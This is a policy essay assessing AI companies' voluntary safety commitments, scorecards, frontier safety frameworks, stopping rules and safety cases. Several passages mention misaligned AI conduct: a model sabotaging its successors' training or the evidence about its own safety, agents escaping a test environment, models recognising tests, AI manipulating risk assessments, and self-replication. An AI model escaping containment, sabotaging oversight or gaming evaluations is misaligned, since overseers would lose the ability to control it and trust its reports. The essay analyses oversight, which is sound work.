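The omission Soares stressed most was independent risk assessment. He proposed that a panel of independent actuaries, the specialists who calculate risks for insurers, estimate how much danger each company creates. They would consider only the risks and leave others to weigh the benefits. Their estimates would help decide whether a company could continue. In theory, the estimates could also determine an insurance premium that the company would pay immediately to the people it puts at risk. Soares argued that every company will say it is being careful enough, and that without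 an outside estimate the public has to take its word for it.

This proposal doesn't depend on his view that the current course leads to extinction. Someone who put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand would have the same reason to want an estimate from somebody other than the company. But the estimate would be hard to make, because actuaries usually work from records of past losses and there are none for AI catastrophes. The panel's figures would rest largely on judgement, and companies would dispute them.

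A nine-country survey that the UK government published with the companies' policies also found majority support in every country for having independent experts test powerful AI, from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore. Seven months later, the Seoul signatories agreed to consider such tests "as appropriate".

Soares wanted four other things from governments, and they ask far more:

- limits on the computing power that developers may use, and more generally on the capabilities of their models
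- central control and monitoring of AI chips
- an indefinite halt to the development of better chips
- a worked-out plan for the moment when the danger becomes acute

The last of these deserves more attention than it got. Suppose the leading companies' tests reveal a danger they can't remove, and they stop, as they promised. If small research groups are not far behind, stopping gains only a little time before somebody else builds the same thing. Soares asked what governments intended to do then, and none of the texts from Bletchley or Seoul contains an answer. A freeze on better chips would help by slowing everyone, but a government could justify it only if it largely shared his view of the danger.

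### Two sets of marks for the same policies

Soares and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, assessed the same replies to the British request within days of each other. For the centre's review, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues assembled fifteen researchers, including specialists in AI regulation, forecasting and security. The team compared each company's policy with the government's 42 practices and gave it two points for each practice it met, one for each it might meet, and none for each it failed to meet. They converted each company's total, out of 84, into a percentage and a letter grade. At least two people checked every score.

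Soares ranked the companies instead, and included comments from Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely and made his own ranking. Neither ranked Inflection, which had joined late, and the Leverhulme group didn't score it either.

| Company | Leverhulme score | Leverhulme grade | Soares's rank | Gray's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | 1 | Joint 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | 3 | 3 |
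| Microsoft | 75% | C | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | 2 | Joint 1 |
| Amazon | 58% | E | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 48% | F | 6 | 6 |

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues write that no company meets more than 82% of the practices, but 82% is a share of the points, and a "maybe" earns half marks. Anthropic's score works out at 69 points out of 84, which it could have reached by clearly meeting as many as 34 practices or as few as 27 (64%). OpenAI's 74% is one point out of 84 below the 75% that Google DeepMind and Microsoft scored, so a single "maybe" in place of a "fails" would have tied all three.

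Anthropic did best partly because it was the only company that had published a policy on capability scaling. It lost most of its points on training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about users' data. Amazon's reply was short and didn't mention model cards or commit to third-party audits. Meta lost marks on security and misuse, which are both harder to control for a company that publishes its model weights.

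None of the six companies met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data. None had prepared properly for the worst cases of misuse, for example by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. All six met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety. The reviewers sensibly concluded that the government had worded this practice too broadly, since a test that every company passes without changing anything can't distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

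### Why the graders disagreed

Soares would have given all six companies an F, though he said some of the Fs were much higher than others. The graders mostly agreed on the order. All of them put Anthropic first or joint first, Amazon fifth and Meta last. They disagreed about how good the best policy was and about OpenAI.

The first disagreement arises because Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues asked whether a policy matched the government's list, while Soares asked whether a company that followed its policy would avoid imposing huge and unnecessary risks on everyone. A policy could match all 42 practices and still fail his test if the practices are too weak, as he believed they were. So Anthropic's 82% and Soares's F don't contradict each other, and neither alone settles whether a reader should rely on Anthropic.

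They also disagreed about OpenAI, which had announced a policy on capability scaling but hadn't published it. The Leverhulme reviewers' method required them to take marks off for this, while Soares and Gray gave OpenAI credit for taking the right problems seriously. Gray thought its plan to solve the alignment of superhuman AI within four years was wildly unrealistic, but he admired the company for making a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, and wished others would do the same.

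The scoring system also gave every practice the same weight. A company that had no idea when it would pause development lost two points, the same as a company that failed on a routine matter of data handling. Gray pointed out that safety from theft and safety in use require different skills. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI were taking safe deployment most seriously, but doubted that either had security as impressive as Amazon's. A single total doesn't show such differences. Microsoft, for example, tied with Google DeepMind in the Leverhulme scores, helped by excellent security. But Gray noticed that Microsoft never mentioned biological weapons or catastrophes of any kind, while Google DeepMind had written about a system helping someone assemble a bioweapon. Soares had originally ranked Microsoft higher and changed his mind when he read this.

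Gray's most useful observation was that such documents often contain little to grade. One company offered up to $15,000 to people who reported security flaws and another up to $20,000, and he couldn't say whether the difference mattered, or whether a company that gave no figure paid more or less. He concluded that a serious assessment would have to look at what the companies had done. That is harder than reading policies and more open to bias, because a grader who already trusts a company will tend to judge its record favorably.

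### The case for asking for little

Speed was one reason the governments asked for less than Soares wanted. Donelan received the companies' policies within about two months of asking. Legislation is slower, and in December 2026, more than three years after the White House commitments, members of the US Congress were still preparing for new debates on AI safety, according to LaCasse.

Another reason was that nobody knew enough to write good rules. The UK government admitted in 2023 that best practices for frontier AI did not yet exist, and Donelan called the exercise "the start of the conversation". Adam Leon Smith of BCS, a professional body for computing, said it is hard to manage the safety of systems too advanced for anyone to have built yet. Because the White House text was only a pledge, the Seoul signatories could adopt a better definition of a frontier model ten months later without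 waiting for a legislature.

Modest requests also attract more companies. Meta replied to Donelan although it had the weakest policy, and a Chinese developer signed in Seoul. Either one seems unlikely to have signed a text that halted the development of better chips. But the least willing participant then strongly influences the wording, which may be how phrases like "if at all" get into a safety commitment.

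Finally, a weak text can be the baseline for a stronger one. The Leverhulme group could grade six companies in a few days only because the government had just published 42 practices to grade them against. The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, and California law now requires large frontier developers to publish them. ABC News reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester. The negotiators could start from texts that many governments have already signed.

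Soares accepted much of this. He thought asking companies for their policies was useful, but objected to treating it as the main task. The two sides disagree about whether modest promises bring stricter rules closer or give legislators an excuse to wait. The California law is some evidence that they bring rules closer, but California is only one state, and nobody can observe what legislators elsewhere would have done if the companies had promised nothing.

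The argument from ignorance has also weakened with time. It justified loose wording in 2023, but it also implies that the wording should tighten as people learn more, as it did between the White House and Seoul commitments. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praising the Dumfries House Principles for going "beyond regulation" to deeper questions about human values. Those questions are worth asking, and the drafters never set out to write a safety standard. But Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon had all promised in Seoul to set thresholds and to stop if they couldn't stay below them. Two and a half years later, they helped to write the principles' ten headings, none of which contains the word "threshold".

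## Whether companies have kept earlier promises

Companies have kept many of their safety promises, especially those that are easy to keep or help to sell a model. Outsiders mostly can't tell whether they have kept the harder ones, such as guarding model weights against insiders. By the end of 2024, all sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments were publishing what their models could do, which also helps to promote the models. Only five had published tests for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

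### The White House commitments, scored

Those counts come from the most thorough check of the commitments so far. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the seven companies that signed in July 2023, eight more that signed that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They counted only what the companies themselves had made public by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports.

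The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per commitment. Two of the four researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving 480 scores each, and supported each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 scores (75.6%), and all four settled the rest by discussion. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so the scores are far from arbitrary, but a gap of one or two indicators between companies means little.

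OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%, although the abstract gives 52% on the journal's website and 54% in the published paper.

The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven companies at zero. The results section of the published paper gives the average as 22.9%. The difference seems to come from an error about Palantir, a data-analysis company that has full marks on weight security in a table but is listed among the eleven zeros in the text. The 17% figure fits the text, which also says that no company got full marks.

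### One indicator in detail

In the White House text, companies promised to set up "a robust insider threat detection program" to protect unreleased weights. Wang and colleagues gave a company the point if its public documents showed that it ran such a programme for its models or AI services.

Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions an insider risk programme. Amazon didn't, because the researchers found nothing specific to Nova, its main family of models. Amazon may well have a programme that covers Nova without having disclosed it. Anthropic would get the same point whether its programme was excellent or existed mainly on paper.

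### What a zero can mean

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that for the other seven, a score of zero can mean either that the company broke its promise or that it kept it without disclosing that it had.

Companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail, since that would help a thief. But a company gives away very little by stating that it has an insider threat programme. Each of the three indicators on weight security was met by at least one company, and the researchers reasonably infer from this that the others could have disclosed more.

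The averages also mix very different companies. Adobe and Salesforce signed the same text as OpenAI, although a promise to guard frontier model weights has little relevance to a company that mostly doesn't build such models. It is more informative to separate the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, from the other ten signatories. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

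| Companies | Average on all 30 indicators | Average on weight security |
|---|---|---|
| All sixteen signatories | 53% | 17% |
| Six Forum members | 74% | 44% |
| Ten others | 41% | 0% |

The Forum members scored much better, and 44% is a fairer figure than 17% for the companies whose weights are most likely to attract thieves. Meta is the only one of the six that scored zero, and it publishes the weights of many of its models anyway. Part of the overall gap comes from the scoring method, because Forum membership alone earned two of the 30 points for sharing information.

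Late signing has less effect on the scores. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off, but leaving it out raises the overall average by less than three percentage points. The companies that signed in September 2023 had fifteen months but averaged 45%, compared with 69% for the original seven. The scores don't cover xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek, which never signed.

The objection about silence does not apply to public reporting, because a company that publishes nothing has not done what it promised. Of the six Forum members, Microsoft had published no evaluations of severe dangers for the model it was scored on. Amazon, Google and Meta had not published their red-teaming results, which the commitment asked for. Amazon, for example, described only its methods. Even OpenAI missed two of the seven reporting indicators, because the researchers found no adequate account of its model's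 limitations or of the uses the model was suited to.

A company could still reply that the promise didn't cover a particular model, since the July 2023 text excluded everything already on the market and the September version covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's main model at the end of 2024 without first establishing that either version covered it.

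### What a point can hide

The scoring can also be too lenient. Anthropic made no models that generate audio or images, so it automatically received all four points for labelling such material. Several other companies benefited in the same way. Without the labelling commitment, the average for the sixteen companies falls from 53% to 47%. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

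A yes-or-no score doesn't measure how well a company did what it promised. A company that red-teams a model for a week gets the same score as one that does so for six months. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the original seven companies signed, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week. An OpenAI whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

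The companies also promised the White House that they would reward people for reporting flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, told Transformer that Google, Microsoft and Meta technically kept this promise, but that their schemes excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. Here too, the White House text was loose enough to allow the exclusion.

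### A missing test at Meta

One clause was specific enough for an outsider to notice if a company broke it. The White House text requires red-teaming to give "significant attention" to a list of areas, including whether a model can make copies of itself. Stein-Perlman said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this.

A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company didn't specifically test for self-replication but did assess its models' ability to carry out cyber operations on their own, which could be considered a precursor. This comes close to admitting a breach. The cyber assessment doesn't replace a self-replication test, because a model that is bad at hacking might still be able to copy itself onto a server its user has rented.

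Meta could have made the stronger defence that none of its models was powerful enough to be covered by the July 2023 commitments, though few companies would want to say that in public.

### The promise to publish a safety framework

The Seoul signatories' safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025. Freshfields, a law firm, read the deadline as covering the thresholds too. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of what companies have published, shows where the twenty signatories stood in March 2025:

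| What they had published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something else | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

That makes twelve out of twenty, or ten of the sixteen companies that signed at the summit itself. xAI's was still a draft.

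The deadline seems to have been effective with companies that were willing to meet it. According to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025), the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve, so at most five can have had one when the year began. METR had already counted twelve by March, so at least seven companies must have published in the first three months of the year, and any of these that missed the deadline were only weeks late. Several published in the week of the summit.

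After that, the count stopped rising. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR still found twelve published frameworks, and the same six signatories had published none. This is the latest full count, so twelve of twenty is the best available figure for the end of 2026, although a smaller company may have published a framework since. At least two of the six were still behind in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that month that Z.ai (the company that signed as Zhipu) had no framework, and they told Mistral to publish a full one.

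Publishing a framework was only part of the promise. METR found no capability thresholds in three frameworks, those from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. If thresholds were due by the Paris summit, as Freshfields says, fewer than half of the twenty signatories have kept the promise in full.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable model from any company, without publishing a model card. Fortune (2025) pointed out two weeks later that Google had promised at the White House, and again in Seoul, to report on its models' abilities and limits, and that such reporting was also part of the G7's code of conduct.

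Google gave several explanations over the next few months. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, the head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the company had published no card because it considered the release "experimental". A spokesperson then told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation would follow. When the card appeared later in April, it was six pages, and Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called its information on safety evaluations "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate" and that a fuller technical report would come with the final version of the model.

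The dispute returned in August, when 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its promises (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The signatories, including former defence secretary Des Browne, asked for a specific timeline for publishing safety reports on future models. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. But Google confirmed to TIME that the institute had no access to the model before its release.

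Google can reasonably argue that it kept to the wording of its commitments. It had promised to report publicly on its models, but the promise set no date, and Google did eventually report. The Seoul text required it to assess the risks before release, which it says it did, and left the use of outside testers largely up to the company. Nobody has shown that the missing model card led to any harm.

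The lawmakers have the better argument about the purpose of the promise. People need to know about a new model's risks when they start using it, and a company that can publish at any later date can hardly ever be late. Calling the release "experimental" does little to justify a delay, because a free model that anyone can use carries the same risks whatever it is called. A clause requiring the card on the day of release would have settled the matter quickly.

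### Independent grades

Other assessors have evaluated the companies' safety practices regardless of what the companies promised. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas. The institute gave them evidence on 37 indicators, gathered up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Each reviewer decided how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

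Anthropic came first with a C+. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), this corresponds to 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades by area for five of the nine companies were:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
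| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

Wang and colleagues' scores are limited by what companies leave unpublished. The survey partly solves this problem by letting companies describe unpublished practices, but the answers are the companies' own accounts. The institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot trace a C- to a particular failing, whereas Wang and colleagues published a reason for every score.

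The level of the grades depends heavily on who is marking. One reviewer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", and a panel less worried about the danger would probably have given higher grades. The ranking is more robust, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also took the top three places in Wang and colleagues' scores, although OpenAI led Anthropic by one indicator in those scores. Positions lower down can change quickly. Since the December 2025 edition, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

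xAI's grade also shows why counting frameworks is a poor measure of safety. It is one of the twelve companies on METR's list, but the reviewers found that no procedure connected a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release. Z.ai, which has no framework at all, ranked above it, though the reviewers put this down largely to Chinese regulation.

Most of this evidence concerns what companies write and how they organise themselves. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a newer kind of rating, which compares how models behave as agents. The ratings differed widely between the leading models, and open-weight models did worst. Such ratings could reveal that a company with good documents has a badly behaved model, but they can't show whether the company ran the tests it promised.

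The reviewers' most serious finding about promises was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. A count of broken promises may leave out pledges that companies dropped before having to act on them, even though people outside the companies had relied on them.

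## Conditions on training, internal use and release

Several companies made pledges to pause that they have since weakened. These were if-then commitments: if a model could do a particular dangerous thing, the company would have certain safeguards in place, and it would pause until they were ready. How far outsiders can rely on such a promise depends on its details. In a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky (2024) works out the details of one example. He is an advocate who helped develop the idea in 2023 and encouraged companies to adopt it, but he is open about the parts that nobody had worked out.

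### A weapons adviser, step by step

Karnofsky imagines a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Such a model would greatly increase the number of people able to make these weapons.

The company first names a dangerous ability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. In his example, a model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

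The commitment next needs a test. Ideally, testers would give determined novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare their results with those of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They can have novices attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless microbe. They can also have a human expert stand in for the model over a chat service, which shows where advice helps most and provides material for quicker tests. The cheapest and most common tests check whether the model can answer questions about chemistry and biology.

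Answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through the whole job, so a model that fails the inexpensive question-based tests is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may not have reached it. A capable model can still fail if the testers prompt it badly or give it too few tools, and a model can pass because it memorised similar questions in training.

For these reasons, Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once tests show the model is near the tripwire. The gap can close quickly. Suppose the job has five hard, independent steps and a novice using the model has a 60% chance of completing each. He finishes all five about 8% of the time. If the next model raises his chance at each step to 75%, he finishes about 24% of the time.

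The company then states two safeguards. It may release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the advice, and it may store the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. It needs both because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A red team tests the first safeguard by trying to get past it, and the safeguard counts as good enough only if the team fails.

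Finally, the company states that it won't release or even store a model if it can't meet both conditions. It would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs, since otherwise it would be training a model it may not be able to keep.

Karnofsky thinks this could appeal both to people who expect the danger soon and to people who doubt it will ever come, because the second group would expect it to require little more than testing. The two groups may stop agreeing once a model gets close to having the ability, because they would then have to settle what "substantial chance" means. In 2024, Karnofsky thought the best models probably lacked the ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to maintain or improve the company's existing protections against this kind of misuse.

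### What the published frameworks share

More companies commit to safeguards than to withholding models or halting development. All twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 describe safeguards on release, and eleven describe security for model weights. Nine give conditions for withholding a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing, and a reassuring test result means little without this. Six companies had all five elements: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

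Naver and Nvidia give conditions for halting development but no capability thresholds, which makes it hard to know when the conditions would apply. Amazon and xAI have thresholds and may hold back a release, but give no conditions for halting development. xAI says it "may utilize" its thresholds. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so a firm rule and a loose one count the same.

### Thresholds and stopping rules at three companies

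Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's thresholds come from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The company was rewriting that framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), but it was still applying the framework's top threshold in September. The Google DeepMind column describes version 3.0, which METR examined in late 2025.

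| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for help with weapons | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe | "High": the model gives such people "meaningful" help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
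| Other dangers covered | Novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| What the company must do | Keep protections at least as strong as its present ones | Minimise the risks "sufficiently" before release and, at "Critical", during development too | Apply safeguards matched to the threshold |
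| When it must stop | In certain cases that depend on its rivals, for example when it is clearly ahead of them | Until it has those safeguards | Under stated conditions, for both release and development |

The thresholds for weapons are similar, and all depend on an adjective, but the stopping rules differ much more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next danger level. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced this with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the second list unilaterally. It promises to delay development and release as needed if it is clearly ahead of its rivals, and it aims to follow the second list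 where it can be confident that they are doing the same. In other cases, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Google DeepMind's stopping rule also had a gap in the 2024 version that Karnofsky quotes, because the company could follow it without ever stopping. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

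Anthropic defines its threshold for automated AI research more exactly. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example of the second condition, computing power triples in a normal year and better methods make it three times as effective, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Outsiders lack the data to do this calculation, and even Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI.

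None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, although it restricted access to Mythos Preview because of that model's hacking abilities. OpenAI does have a cyber threshold, and it affected the company's work on its coming model, Astra. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and paused some of the work. OpenAI was using a buffer, much as Karnofsky recommends. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave the Hugging Face hack as a second reason for caution. According to SmarterX, a site about AI for businesses, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold.

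On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards. The rule allowed OpenAI to release such a model if the company judged its safeguards sufficient.

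### Rewriting one clause

OpenAI's rule for the High threshold is that it won't release a model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Nobody outside the company could show that it had broken this rule, short of a disaster. A version that outsiders could check might look like this for biological weapons, though the numbers are only illustrative:

| Part | New wording |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model raises the share of novices who complete five laboratory tasks by 20 percentage points. |
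| Test | 400 science graduates with no training in microbiology attempt the tasks on a harmless microbe. Half use the model with its refusals switched off, and half use only the internet. |
| Safety margin | The safeguards fall due at a measured rise of 10 points. |
| Deadline | The company publishes the result at least 14 days before release. |
| Decision-maker | An outside evaluator, whom the company can't dismiss during the process, decides whether the model and its safeguards have passed. |
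| Consequence | If the rise is 10 points or more, the company doesn't release the model until twenty specialists have tried for four weeks, and failed, to get a full answer to any of fifty secret questions. If it releases the model anyway, it must withdraw it within 24 hours and lose a deposit. |

A journalist could catch some breaches of this clause just by comparing two dates. The evaluator would catch the rest, provided it was independent.

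The margin matters because trial results vary by chance. Suppose a model sits exactly at the threshold, so that 30% of novices succeed with it and 10% without it. In a trial with 200 people in each group, chance would typically move the measured difference by about 4 points. If safeguards were required only at a measured difference of 20 points, the trial would fail to trigger them half the time. With the trigger at 10 points, it would fail to do so about once in 200 trials. With the same 10-point trigger but only 50 people in each group, it would fail about once in ten trials, so a company could undo much of the margin's protection by running a small trial.

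Following the rewritten clause would be expensive, though the company could save money by skipping the trial for models that do badly on the cheap question tests. A more serious objection is that 20 points is arbitrary, and experts might reasonably argue for 5 or 40. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds because it wants flexibility while the science is young. But a company could let itself change the number until a trial begins, which would only stop it from deciding what counts as dangerous after seeing the result.

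### Before release

Conditions that apply only at release would not have covered the Hugging Face hack, and they do not prevent theft of the weights before release. Anthropic's policy also identifies the danger that a misaligned model inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety.

Extending the rules raises practical objections. Researchers can't test a model without running it, and they need to use advanced models to study how to make them safe. Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI's new system takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors, according to SmarterX, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Outsiders can't see internal use, so a company could break a promise about it with little risk of detection.

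These are good arguments against banning internal use but weaker ones against regulating it. A company could promise to test each new model in a sealed environment, then let a small group of staff use it, and only then let it work on AI research. The environment would have to be sealed before the first test, since OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

Anthropic's policy relies mostly on reporting. If the company determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It can keep using the model during that time.

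Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. This is unusually specific for a promise about internal use. But the company describes the wait as experimental, and it applies only to that kind of research. Anthropic also seems to decide which models advance the frontier.

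### Capability or residual risk

A company can measure a model's capabilities before building any safeguards. The public ultimately cares about residual risk, but that depends on things that are much harder to measure, such as how many people will try to misuse the model.

Suppose 1,000 people a year seek a model's help with a weapon, the safeguards stop 99.9% of them, and the one who gets through has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. That comes to an average of one catastrophe a century. Now suppose that the number of attempts, the share that get through and the chance of success could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The true rate could then be anywhere from ten catastrophes a year to one in 100,000 years. A company that wants to release its model can choose an estimate from that range that makes the risk look acceptable, without lying.

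The argument against setting conditions by capabilities alone is that a very capable model behind good safeguards may be safer than a weaker one whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's first framework dealt with this by scoring models with their safeguards in place. OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or below, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Under version 2, OpenAI uses a model's capabilities to decide when safeguards are necessary, then assesses whether they are good enough.

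The order in version 2 seems better, as long as somebody tests the safeguards against a stated standard. Capability is easier to measure than the strength of the safeguards, so capability should trigger the rule, and the strength of the safeguards should decide whether the company can go ahead.

Both approaches can overlook what a model tends to do when nobody is trying to misuse it. The European Union's code of practice, which METR quotes, lets companies add such tendencies to thresholds they define mainly by capability. It also requires thresholds to be measurable and at least one to be a level the model hasn't yet reached. Without that last requirement, a company whose model had crossed every threshold would have promised nothing about the next model.

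### Safety cases

Under most frameworks, a company looks for signs of danger and may go ahead if it doesn't find them. If it had to make a safety case, it would need to argue from evidence that the model is safe enough for a particular use, and it could not go ahead if the argument failed.

The main reason to want this is that clean test results are becoming harder to trust. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a separate sabotage risk report on the model anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than an earlier one.

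The company's later *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of the structure of a safety case. Its argument about misalignment rests on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment throughout its behaviour without Anthropic knowing, and a third is that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

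This is more useful to a critic than a table of test scores, because the critic can dispute one claim at a time. But the estimated risk depends heavily on what probabilities the words stand for. If "very unlikely" meant 2% and "somewhat likely" meant 60%, the chance of a catastrophe from this source would be at most 0.8%. If they meant 10% and 50%, it could be as high as 5%, which few people would accept.

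A developer that writes its own safety case has a stake in the conclusion. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company must be able to make "very confident safety cases and claims" so that people aren't anxious. A case written to calm people is likely to leave out the most worrying evidence. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, although the company says it would ultimately be best for third parties to judge such arguments across the industry.

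AI could also make the evidence less reliable. Anthropic's August report includes a review by its own model, Claude, and the company warns in its policy that more capable AI systems may do much of the research behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate it. In that case, a human reviewer would have to establish which evidence the model could have affected before relying on it.

It may be impossible to make a sound safety case for a much more capable model. A strict requirement would then amount to a halt, which gives some people a reason to support it and companies a reason to ask for a looser standard. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but says it can't guarantee the result on its own at the highest one.

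### Whether anything short of halting is enough

Soares wanted companies to promise by default not to build anything more capable. Amodei (2026) disagrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He does want development to slow down. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but outsiders cannot check what it believes. According to Fortune (2026), the company had supported a pause in June, on condition that several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped on the same terms.

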